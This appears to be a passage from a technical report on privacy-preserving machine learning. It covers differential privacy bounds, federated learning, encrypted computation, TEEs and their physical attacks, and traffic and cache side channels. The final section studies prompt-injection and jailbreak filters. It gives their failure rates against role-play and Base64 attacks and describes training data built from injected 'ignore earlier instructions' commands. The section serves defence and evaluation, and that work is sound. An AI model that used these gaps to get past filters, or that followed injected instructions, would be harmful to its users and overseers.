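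Abadi and colleagues did this by using the fact that the noise follows a bell curve. For each possible output o, the privacy loss is

ln(P[M(D) = o] / P[M(D′) = o])

The privacy loss varies with the noise and is usually far below its worst value. "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" introduced the moments accountant, which computes a summary of how the loss is distributed at each step, adds these summaries, and converts the total into ε and δ. In one of the paper's examples, training has 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The advanced composition theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34, while the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. The accountant's ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long about doubles it.

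A lower ε from better accounting does not give anyone more privacy, because the model and its noise are the same in both calculations. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) reported a classifier for which simple addition gave an ε of 8,421 and a close relative of the moments accountant gave 10. Their membership inference attack implied only that the true ε was at least 0.04, so it lay somewhere between 0.04 and 10. The attack was simple, and a stronger one might have raised the lower bound.

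The small totals depend on independent sampling in step 1 of the algorithm. Abadi and colleagues assumed this in their analysis, but noted that practical code shuffles the examples and cuts the shuffled list into batches. With independent sampling at q = 0.01, a given record has about a 37 per cent chance of being in none of 100 batches, whereas shuffling puts it in exactly one. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), leading implementations still shuffle but report ε as if they had sampled independently. The reported ε may therefore not apply to the algorithm that was run. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved that the two guarantees can differ substantially when training passes over the data many times. They also built a system that samples independently at large scale, so a developer can avoid the problem with some extra engineering work.

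### The limit on membership inference

Let D be a training set that contains a patient's record, and D′ the same set without it. An attacker's method, whatever it is, looks at the model and decides whether her record was in the training data. Let S be the set of all models for which it decides "yes". Then P[M(D′) ∈ S] is the attack's false positive rate, the chance that it names a record that was not there. P[M(D) ∈ S] is its true positive rate, the chance that it names a record that was. Putting both into the definition gives

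true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The derivation assumes nothing about the attacker's computing power or knowledge. It holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset, can read the model's parameters and has seen the noisy gradient from each step. Kairouz and colleagues showed that the limit on the two error rates, together with the same limit with the rates swapped, is equivalent to differential privacy.

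False positive rates matter because attackers often look for a few people among many. Suppose an attacker tests a million people, of whom 1,000 were in a hospital's training data, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The attack wrongly names about 1,000 people. At ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the true positive rate is at most 7.39 × 0.1 per cent, or about 0.74 per cent, so the attack correctly names at most about seven of the 1,000 patients, who would make up less than 1 per cent of the people on its list.

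At ε = 8 the same formula gives 298 per cent, which is no limit at all. The mirror-image condition gives 99.97 per cent, which is hardly better. But this is a weakness of summarising a training run by a single pair of numbers. Gomez, Kulynych and Kaissis (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, pointed out that one pair can leave room for highly accurate attacks that a fuller analysis of the same training rules out. They recommend reporting a single number μ, the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1 that are as hard to tell apart as the models trained with and without a record. They found that μ describes DP-SGD with almost no error. The limit is then

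true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve, as in randomised smoothing. Training with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ ≈ 1.67. The limit at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is therefore Φ(−3.09 + 1.67), or about 7.7 per cent. The table compares the two limits at that false positive rate and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Limit on true positives from ε and δ alone | Limit from μ |
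|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | none in practice | 7.7% |

At ε = 8, even the better figure means only weak protection. In the hospital example, the attack could correctly identify 77 patients, and an attacker with outside knowledge could narrow the list further.

Other summaries can mislead in the same way. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) considers training that keeps the total variation distance between the distributions of models trained with and without a given record to at most 0.10. This limit alone allows a membership inference attack a true positive rate of up to 10.1 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, while a finer bound on the same training allows at most 0.92 per cent.

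Experimenters can also use the inequality to check a privacy claim, because an attack's results give a lower bound on ε. If an attack reaches 5 per cent true positives at 0.1 per cent false positives, ε must be at least ln(0.05/0.001), or about 3.9, when δ is negligible. A developer who claimed ε = 2 has made a mistake in the code or the accounting.

### Reconstructing a record

An attacker who can rebuild a record can also tell that it was in the data, so a limit on membership inference also limits reconstruction. A bound proved directly for reconstruction is often much stronger. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) includes a proof of such a bound for pure ε-differential privacy, where the attacker knows every training record but one. If the best guess made without seeing the model succeeds with probability κ, then a guess made after seeing it succeeds with probability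 at most κ · e^ε.

If an attacker wants the four digits on a car's number plate in a training photograph and has no other clues, κ = 1/10,000. The chance of success is then at most 0.07 per cent at ε = 2 and 30 per cent at ε = 8. For a random nine-digit patient number, the chance is at most about three in a million even at ε = 8. A value of ε that is too large to hide membership may therefore still protect a long, random secret. The protection is much weaker if the attacker has already narrowed the possibilities to ten, because the bound at ε = 2 is then 74 per cent.

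Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derived tighter bounds from the details of the algorithm. They fixed the guarantee at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, trained for 100 steps, and gave the attacker ten equally likely candidates, so a blind guess would succeed 10 per cent of the time. When each step sampled 1 per cent of the data, the bound was about 20 per cent and their best attack succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. When each step sampled 99 per cent, the bound was about 35 per cent and the attack succeeded about 32 per cent of the time. The attacks came close to the bounds, so the bounds cannot be tightened much further. The risk of reconstruction can also differ considerably under the same ε and δ.

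### Further use of the model and further use of the data

Nothing anyone does with a private model after training can weaken its privacy guarantee, provided they do not use the training data again. Mathematicians call this post-processing, and the proof is short. The models that lead to a particular answer form a set of training outputs, and the definition of differential privacy already covers every such set. An operator can answer unlimited questions with the model, compress it, publish its parameters or train it further on other data, and the original ε still holds for the original records. This is a big practical advantage over a database that answers statistical queries with noise, where every new answer uses the data again and adds to the total privacy loss.

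Training a second model on the same patients does use the data again. If a hospital retrains every month at ε = 2 and releases each version, simple addition gives a total ε of 24 after a year for a patient whose record is in all twelve. Choosing a learning rate or clipping length also counts, because a developer who trains 50 models and releases the most accurate one has let the data influence the choice. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* explains that this selection must also be private for the overall guarantee to hold.

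One person may also contribute many records. If each record has a pure guarantee of ε = 2 and a patient has ten records, removing one of them can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e². Removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The patient's own guarantee is therefore ε = 20, which is useless in practice.

The guarantee is weaker still when δ is positive, because the standard theorem multiplies δ by k·e^((k−1)ε) for k records. For ten records at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives a δ of about 6,600, which is useless as a bound because δ is a probability. The guarantee is also weak under the finer analysis with μ, which multiplies μ by ten and so raises the limit on an attack's true positive rate from 0.48 to 97 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

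The remedy is to make the person the unit of privacy. The trainer combines the gradients from all of a patient's records in a batch and clips the result, so her ten records together can move the model no further than another patient's single record. This protection is stronger but harder to achieve. A hospital with 500,000 records from 50,000 patients now has to hide each patient among 50,000 rather than each record among 500,000, so it has to accept more noise or a larger ε. Hospitals know which records belong to whom, but a developer who collects text from the web often doesn't, and may have to protect individual sequences or documents instead.

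### Facts outside the guarantee

A model can harm a person without learning anything from that person's record. Suppose a privately trained model shows that smokers at a clinic have a higher risk of some disease, and an insurer raises the premium of a smoker who was a patient there. Karmitsa and colleagues do not count this as a violation of differential privacy, because the insurer would have reached the same conclusion without his record. Any definition that prevented such conclusions would also prevent the clinic from learning about smoking.

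The same principle weakens protection for secrets that many records share. Suppose 300 e-mails in a company's training data contain an employee's private phone number, and the unit of privacy is one e-mail. Removing any one of them hardly changes the model, which can learn the number from the other 299. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, noted that protecting single sentences is insufficient unless the developer first removes all repeated references to a sensitive fact. Software can delete exact copies fairly easily, but it will miss the same secret in different words. Making the person the unit helps if the employee wrote all 300 e-mails, but not if 300 colleagues each wrote one, because her number would still appear in 300 units.

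DP-SGD also assumes that whoever trains the model may see the data. The noise protects patients from people who later obtain the model, but the hospital or its contractor still reads every record during training. The guarantee also doesn't cover prompts sent to the finished model, because they were not part of the training data. Tramèr and colleagues saw a conflict between protecting the people in the training data and protecting the people who use the model. A large model can often reach good accuracy with strong differential privacy, but it has to run in a data centre, so its users must send their text to someone else. A small model can run on a user's own phone, but may need training without differential privacy to be accurate enough. Better small models ease the conflict, as would a way to run large models on data that the operator cannot read.

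### Public pretraining

Most private training of large models begins with a model that someone else has trained on public data, usually text or images from the web. The developer then adapts it to sensitive data with DP-SGD. Starting from a publicly trained model greatly improves accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues compared results on ImageNet, where the best private training from scratch had reached 39 per cent accuracy at ε = 8, while a model first trained on 4 billion web images reached 87 per cent at ε = 1.

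They object that ε covers only the adaptation, although web data also contains personal information. In their example, a company adapts GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², an extremely strong guarantee. A man named Peter W. types the beginning of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company is invented, but Peter W. is real, and GPT-2 had memorised his number, which he had put in a report to the government years earlier. GPT-2's training data also included a chat log of several thousand messages about politics, whose participants probably did not know it had been published.

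One reply is that the harm occurred when the information went online, before any training. Tramèr and colleagues answer that a model can spread the information far beyond its original context, much as gathering a stranger's scattered personal details and posting them together does new harm. Another reply is that the public needs to understand better what differential privacy covers. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that explanations will be enough, since people already struggle with the guarantee when it applies to all the data. The dispute is about what a developer may fairly call private, and the theorem remains correct for the records used in the adaptation. A reader of any published ε needs to know which data it covers.

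Tramèr and colleagues also question whether the accuracy figures will carry over to sensitive data. CIFAR-10, a standard test for private training, contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, all of which also appear in ImageNet. A model pretrained on ImageNet therefore has little left to learn when it is adapted to CIFAR-10 with differential privacy. Medical records may have no such public counterpart. A later study by Leonard Berrada and colleagues found that public pretraining followed by private adaptation came close to the best non-private accuracy on chest X-rays, which is somewhat encouraging. However, the study did not include a model trained privately from scratch, so it is unclear how much the public images contributed.

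Developers could remove the objection by pretraining only on carefully chosen sources or on data whose owners have agreed to it. They could also use differential privacy from the first step of pretraining, as with *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with one billion parameters. This extends the guarantee to the web text, but the difficulty over the unit of privacy returns, because the web repeats the same personal facts on many pages and a developer rarely knows who each page is about.

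## Computing on data the operator cannot read

Even with differential privacy, the contractor who trains a model can read the records, and the supplier who runs it can read every prompt. Federated learning, homomorphic encryption, secure multiparty computation and trusted execution environments (TEEs) address this exposure. Each replaces trust in the operator with trust in something else, and the overhead ranges from a few per cent to a factor of thousands.

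### Federated learning and secure aggregation

Suppose 50 hospitals want to train one model without pooling their records. A server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it briefly on its own records and returns only the change in the parameters, called the update. The server averages the updates, and the cycle repeats. No record leaves a hospital, but the updates depend on the records and can reveal them.

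In the simplest case, an attacker can recover a training input from its gradients by division. An artificial neuron computes z = w·x + b from an input x, where w and b are its parameters. If J is the error, the gradient for w is (∂J/∂z)·x and the gradient for b is ∂J/∂z, so dividing the first by the second gives x. For example, if a hospital trains only on the record of a patient with a blood pressure of 140 and an age of 52, the gradients for the two weights might be −28 and −10.4 and the gradient for b −0.2. Dividing each weight's gradient by −0.2 gives 140 and 52.

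Deeper networks and larger batches mix the inputs, so attackers use a search called gradient inversion. They start with a random input, compute the gradient it would produce and adjust the input until that gradient matches the one the hospital sent. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han used this method to recover images and text from shared gradients. Jonas Geiping and colleagues extended the attack in 2020 to deep networks that had already been trained. When they attacked the average gradient of 100 small photographs, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the originals. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that some of the strongest attacks assumed the attacker knew the labels and certain statistics of the batch, and weakened when the attacker did not. Averaging over many records lowers the risk, but a hospital cannot rely on it to protect every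 patient.

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server and reveals only the sum. Suppose devices A, B and C hold the updates 5, 7 and 9. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 4, A and C on 2, and B and C on 10.

| Device | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 4 − 2 | 7 |
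| B | 7 | − 4 + 10 | 13 |
| C | 9 | + 2 − 10 | 1 |

The server receives 7, 13 and 1 and adds them up. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server can recover only the total, 21. Real systems use large masks and arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock. A masked value is then equally likely to be any number in the range, so it reveals nothing about the original.

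Phones often lose their connection. If C drops out before sending, the server holds 7 + 13 = 20 instead of 5 + 7 = 12, because the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google solved this problem in 2017. Each device splits the secret used to generate its masks into pieces and gives them to the other devices beforehand, so that enough of the remaining devices can together help the server remove a missing device's masks. But if C's message is only late, a server that has learned C's masks could turn the 1 back into 9. Each device therefore also adds a private mask. The other devices help the server remove either a device's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

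Secure aggregation has low overhead for a cryptographic method. With 1,024 participants and about a million values each, the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues required 1.73 times as much communication as sending the values openly. Participants still have to trust that enough of the others are honest. If the server's operator controls B and C, it can subtract 7 and 9 from 21 and recover A's value. An operator who can register fake devices could do this to any participant, so the system needs a way to confirm that participants are real. The sum can also reveal something about an unusual participant, and developers often add differential privacy to limit this.

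### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers that it cannot read. A toy version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this is possible. The client wants to encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1. It keeps an odd number p secret and sends

c = m + 2r + pq

where r is a small random number and q a large one. To decrypt, the client divides c by p and checks whether the remainder is odd (m = 1) or even (m = 0).

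With p = 101, the client might encrypt a 1 as 1 + 2·3 + 101·20 = 2,027 and another 1 as 1 + 2·2 + 101·13 = 1,318. The server does not know p, but it can multiply the two numbers and return 2,671,586. The client divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it decrypts the result as 1, the correct product of the two bits. Real schemes use enormous numbers because ones this small are not secure.

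The main difficulty is that the random part that hides each bit grows with every multiplication, in this example from 7 and 5 to 35. If the server multiplies by 1,318 once more, that part becomes 175, which is larger than p. The client then gets a remainder of 74, which is even, and wrongly reads the answer as 0. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way to refresh an encrypted number by having the server run the decryption procedure on it in encrypted form. Refreshing allows calculations of any length, but it takes a great deal of computing.

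Much of a neural network consists of additions and multiplications, which these schemes handle directly. Non-linear steps come between them. One common step replaces every negative number with zero, and language models also use exponentials and divisions to decide how much weight to give each earlier word. A scheme that offers only addition and multiplication must approximate these steps with polynomials. A closer approximation usually needs more multiplications, and therefore more refreshing.

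Secure multiparty computation avoids encrypted arithmetic by splitting each number into shares held by several servers. With arithmetic that wraps round at 100, a client can split the value 6 into 83 and 23, since 83 + 23 = 106, which wraps to 6. Each server sees one random-looking number. To multiply the hidden value by 3, each server triples its own share, giving 49 and 69 after wrapping. The client adds the results and gets 118, which wraps to 18.

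Multiplying two hidden values requires the servers to exchange masked messages, and non-linear steps require many more. To decide whether a hidden number is negative, the servers must work together through it almost bit by bit, because neither share contains the answer. The network between the servers can therefore limit the speed more than their processors do. The client also has to trust that the servers will not pool their shares, so companies with different owners should run them.

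Neither homomorphic encryption nor multiparty computation is ready for ordinary chatbots. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times in both computing time and data size, and found multiparty computation similarly impractical. Even a simple network that recognises handwritten digits takes minutes under homomorphic encryption. With a slowdown of 10,000 times, a server that normally needs 20 milliseconds for each token (a word or piece of a word) would need 200 seconds, and a 300-token answer would take almost 17 hours. In 2023 Ye Dong and colleagues, using multiparty computation among three servers, needed about five minutes to produce one token from a language model with 7 billion parameters.

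The cost is much lower when only a small part of the work has to happen in encrypted form. Help Net Security's *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* describes a 2026 doctoral dissertation by Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel at Istanbul Technical University. Yüksel combined federated learning with homomorphic encryption, so that simulated hospitals trained on their own data and a server combined their contributions without decrypting them. The data were about 21,800 public recordings of heart activity, divided among the hospitals in different ways:

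- When the hospitals held different patients but the same kinds of measurement, encryption added roughly 30 per cent to the computation.
- When they held different information about the same patients, it added around 450 per cent.
- In the most complicated arrangement, it added 1,200 per cent, which makes the computation 13 times as expensive.

A likely reason is that hospitals with different patients can train separately and only need their updates summed. If one hospital has a patient's heart recording and another has the diagnosis, neither can compute the model's error alone, so they have to exchange protected values throughout training. Accuracy stayed between about 97 and 99.9 per cent in all arrangements.

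The protection assumes that the server follows the protocol, even if its operator tries to learn about the data. Homomorphic encryption alone does not prove that the server did the calculation it was supposed to do. Chrapek and colleagues count this as a weakness compared with TEEs, which protect the computation against tampering as well as snooping.

### Trusted execution environments

Cloud companies usually divide a physical computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The software that manages them, called a hypervisor, can normally read everything in their memory, but a TEE prevents this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on the chip maker AMD's version, explains that the processor encrypts each protected machine's memory with a separate key that the hypervisor never holds. The processor decrypts data only when they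 return to the chip. Encryption alone would not stop a malicious hypervisor from swapping two encrypted pages of memory or putting an old page back, so the hardware also checks for such changes. The hypervisor can still stop the machine, which encryption cannot prevent.

Intel offers two versions, SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Large language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and some of NVIDIA's have a confidential mode, in which the protected machine and the GPU agree on a key and encrypt the data that pass between them. Chrapek and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, while the later B100 encrypts both. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found that the mode protects bulk data but leaves some metadata unencrypted,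 and that its proprietary parts are hard for outsiders to examine.

Isolation is of little use to a customer who cannot tell a real TEE from an ordinary server. Attestation is meant to solve this. Before a client sends a prompt, the check runs roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a fresh random number, so that the server can't answer with an old report.
2. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software that the protected machine started with. It signs a report that includes the fingerprint and the random number, using a key that derives from secrets built into the chip.
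3. The GPU signs a report on its own state.
4. The client, or a checking service that it trusts, confirms that the signatures lead back to the chip makers and that no maker has revoked the certificates. It then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones.
5. If everything matches, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the software inside the TEE can read it.

The fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. A machine running a program with a backdoor will still produce a valid report. Somebody therefore has to examine the code, publish it so that others can reproduce the fingerprint, and keep the approved list up to date. Gaps in what the fingerprint covers can also defeat the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a message-summarising feature that found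 inputs attestation did not measure and checks the system did not make. Meta fixed these problems before launch.

Administrators can also get round the isolation with ordinary management tools. Many companies manage their cloud software with Kubernetes, which lets administrators open a command line inside a running machine. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that this works even inside a protected virtual machine, so an administrator can read the data that the TEE was supposed to hide. Their system attests the application too, giving the decryption keys only to a program with the right fingerprint. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory.

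TEEs add far less overhead than cryptography, though measurements vary widely. Chrapek and colleagues ran the Llama 2 models on Intel processors and an H100, and Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on NVIDIA's H200. The table gives their results.

| Hardware | Overhead | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | 5–6% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Intel TDX, one processor | 6–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
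| Intel TDX, two processors | 12–24% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| NVIDIA H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| NVIDIA H200 with Intel TDX, short prompts | 35–63% | Schambach and colleagues |

On two processors, SGX's overhead rose to as much as 230 per cent, mainly because its software does not place data in the memory nearest to the processor that needs them. The gap between the two GPU results is harder to explain. The H200 figures come from prompts and answers of 128 tokens, and the overhead was highest when the system handled one request at a time. Encrypted transfers and the start of each GPU program add a roughly fixed delay, which matters more when the rest of the work takes less time. The two groups also used different software. An operator should measure the overhead of a real service with that service's own traffic.

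### Physical attacks on memory

A client of a TEE must trust the chip maker, its cryptographic keys and the code inside the protected machine. Asad and colleagues add that the client must trust whoever physically hosts the computer not to tamper with it. Several groups tested this last assumption in 2025.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a small circuit board for an attack called Battering RAM. The board sits between a server's processor and its memory. According to KU Leuven, it costs less than 50 euros, and the attack works on Intel and AMD servers if the attacker has limited physical access to the motherboard. Maintenance staff at a data centre would have such access. The researchers said the attack leaves no trace.

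Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked servers with the newer DDR5 memory using second-hand equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. Earlier work had put the price of a comparable set-up at around 170,000 dollars. They needed physical access and control of the server's operating system, both of which a dishonest operator has. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reported that the attack takes three minutes.

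Both attacks exploit the way current server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn something from repetitions. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers avoided this by changing the encryption at every write. The makers gave up that protection in server chips partly to gain speed and to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

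TEE.fail describes an attack that does more than expose one machine's data. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to certify an Intel machine from a computer whose security status was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for programs running without any protection, and the client's check would accept them. They also passed off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. A customer could therefore see valid certificates for both the processor and the GPU while the operator read every prompt.

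AMD and Intel said they had never promised protection against such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD wrote that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), took the same position. In reply to Battering RAM and a related attack, Intel had recommended an integrity mode on newer processors for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also advised customers to understand how well the computers they rely on are physically protected.

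Asad and colleagues, who work at the company Confidential.ai, argue that the attacks confirm the makers were right to leave physical access out of the guarantee. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs so that customers need not trust the operator at all. The two views are compatible, but the objection matters more to customers, because in most clouds the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the building, so customers still have to trust its staff. A TEE still gives valuable protection against intruders who break into the cloud company's software and administrators who work remotely, but much less against the company itself or a government that can compel it.

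Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation reports of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation.

Better encryption would require new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers waiting for it unrealistic. Some services have instead begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. These checks make forged reports harder to use, but they again require trust in a company and its premises, which attestation was supposed to replace.

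### Why a TEE is not end-to-end encryption

In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the company that carries the messages has only encrypted text on its servers. Companies now want to add AI features, such as summaries of long chats, and these often need more computing power than a phone has.

In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined the proposal to run AI features for messaging apps in trusted execution environments (TEEs). *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) contrasts this proposal with end-to-end encryption, which helps provide mathematical guarantees that the company cannot read the messages. Portnoy and Klosowski see a conflict when the computation moves to the company's server, and are less concerned about AI features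 that run entirely on the user's device.

The attacks of 2025 support this distinction. A TEE holds readable messages inside a computer that the company owns, so the user depends on the chip's design, its maker's keys and the company's conduct in its data centre. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg made a similar argument about a messaging system that Meta had built, and called the promises of confidential cloud computing shaky against an adversary as powerful as Meta. Homomorphic encryption would come closer to the guarantee of end-to-end encryption, but it is too slow for this use. The practical choices today for a user who wants that guarantee are a model small enough to run on the phone or no AI feature in the conversation.

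A TEE may still be a great improvement for data that would otherwise go to an ordinary server. A clinic that already sends its patients' questions to a cloud model loses only some speed and money by moving to a well-attested TEE. The objection applies when a company uses the TEE to justify collecting messages it could not read before.

### Traffic, caches and answers

Even perfect isolation of the computation leaves some information visible from outside. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model produces it. Standard web encryption hides the words, but an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. An observer on the network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, can therefore record the size and timing of every piece.

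In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the subject of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, many times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

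McDonald and Bar Or also estimated the results if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target subject. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find at least 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations without a single false alarm. For several models, however, the projected share of correct alarms drops straight from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent when the observer tries to find half of the target conversations. One false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated questions would cause a drop of that size. "No false alarms" may therefore mean none in a sample of that size, and among 10,000 conversations there could still be several for each real target. Surveillance of a whole population would then be less accurate than the projection suggests, though an observer who watches one person over many conversations could do better.

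The researchers tested three partial fixes on GPT-4o mini, where they worked less well than on most models. Randomly padding each message lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent, and removed most of the risk for most other models. Adding fake messages lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 per cent but doubled or tripled the traffic. By November 2025 OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed fixes, but some other providers had declined to.

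Prompt caching can also leak information. To save money, providers commonly store the intermediate results for text that begins many prompts and reuse them. A cached prompt usually gets a faster answer, so if customers share a cache, one of them can test whether another recently sent a particular text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) found prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers in autumn 2024. Most providers now separate the caches of different customers.

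An intermediary can undo the separation of caches between accounts. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many model providers, usually under its own account. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested it with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. He found no cache sharing between accounts when he used the providers directly, but he found it at all three through OpenRouter's default mode. At Groq, every test prompt from one account produced a cache hit for another, compared with 4.8 per cent at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when customers used their own provider accounts through OpenRouter.

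In Fahey's tests the attacker already knew 95 per cent of the victim's text and learned only whether it was in the cache, so he did not reconstruct anyone's prompt. Earlier research describes how an attacker could extend such guesses token by token. That would be most realistic for a text with a predictable beginning, such as a form letter with a patient's name in it. A TEE would not automatically prevent this leak, because it separates the computation from the machine's operator but does not separate customers of the same service from each other.

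The model's answer is the last place where data can leak, because somebody has to receive it in readable form whichever of the four techniques protected the computation. If the model that the 50 hospitals trained together has memorised a sentence from a patient's letter, a user may still extract it with ordinary prompts, however carefully the hospitals hid their updates from the server.

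## Experiments on input filters

The theorems about input filters show that, for some models, no fast filter can stop every attack. Researchers have used experiments to measure how often a filter fails in practice and how hard an attacker has to work, which the theorems do not show.

### How developers build a learned filter

To build a learned filter, a developer collects harmless prompts and known attacks, labels them, and trains a small language model to tell them apart. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three well-known filters built this way: PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector. All three are adapted from BERT, an older language model used mainly to classify text. Google's filter, Model Armor, is proprietary. One common version of PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, about 1 per cent as many as a small chatbot with 8 billion,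 so it needs little computing power.

The trained filter scores each text by estimating the probability that it is an attack. The operator chooses a threshold and rejects any text that scores above it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets PromptGuard's threshold at 0.5 because PromptGuard's scores usually fall below 0.2 or above 0.8. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless text.

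Even a filter with a small false positive rate can block more harmless messages than attacks, because most text is harmless. Suppose a clinic's assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of everything else. It will block 95 attacks and 999 harmless messages. The errors also add up when an assistant reads many documents for one task. If the filter wrongly rejects 2 per cent of documents, an assistant that reads 20 of them will lose at least one document in about a third of its tasks.

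A filter may recognise only attacks that resemble its training examples. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu et al., 2026) tested several filters on ten kinds of jailbreak. PromptGuard flagged every prompt based on two well-known role-play templates but no prompts written in Base64. Llama Guard 4, a larger Meta model that judges whether a text is harmful, flagged every Base64 prompt but only 49 per cent of the prompts based on one role-play template and 65 per cent of those based on the other. Overall, PromptGuard detected 53 to 59 per cent of the attacks, depending on which chatbot it protected. Llama Guard 4 detected 69 to 73 per cent when it could also check the chatbot's answers.

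Chang and colleagues built a filter that keeps adding to its library of known attacks. It searches the web for new ones and also adds any prompt that passes the input check but produces an answer that the output check flags. It caught 93 to 94 per cent of the jailbreaks. Without its initial library, it caught 3 per cent at first and 80 per cent after seeing about 90 attack prompts. This method can reduce the time for which a new jailbreak works, but the filter can add a jailbreak from the prompts it receives only if the output check flags the answer.

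### Removing injected instructions

A filter that rejects a web page also discards whatever the user needed from it. DataFilter, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2025, is an input transformation that tries to delete only the injected instructions and pass on the rest. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, trained as follows:

1. Take about 19,000 examples from a public dataset, each with a request and a text that the request applies to.
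2. Insert an instruction from a different example into the text. Sometimes add a command to ignore earlier instructions, or a fake answer that makes the original task look finished.
3. Train the model to output the text without the inserted instruction.
4. Also train it on every example without an insertion, so that it learns to copy harmless text unchanged.

Early versions of the model sometimes invented an ending for a text after deleting an injection. The researchers therefore cut some training texts short, which taught the model to stop where its input stopped.

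DataFilter also reads the user's request, because many harmless texts, such as to-do lists, contain commands. A version trained without the request stopped every attack in one test by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including ones that users needed.

Most of the results below come from all or part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 97 tasks for agents, which are language models that use tools, in simulated e-mail, banking, travel and workplace chat systems. Experimenters plant prompt injections in what the tools return and measure how often the agent carries out the attacker's task and how often it completes the user's.

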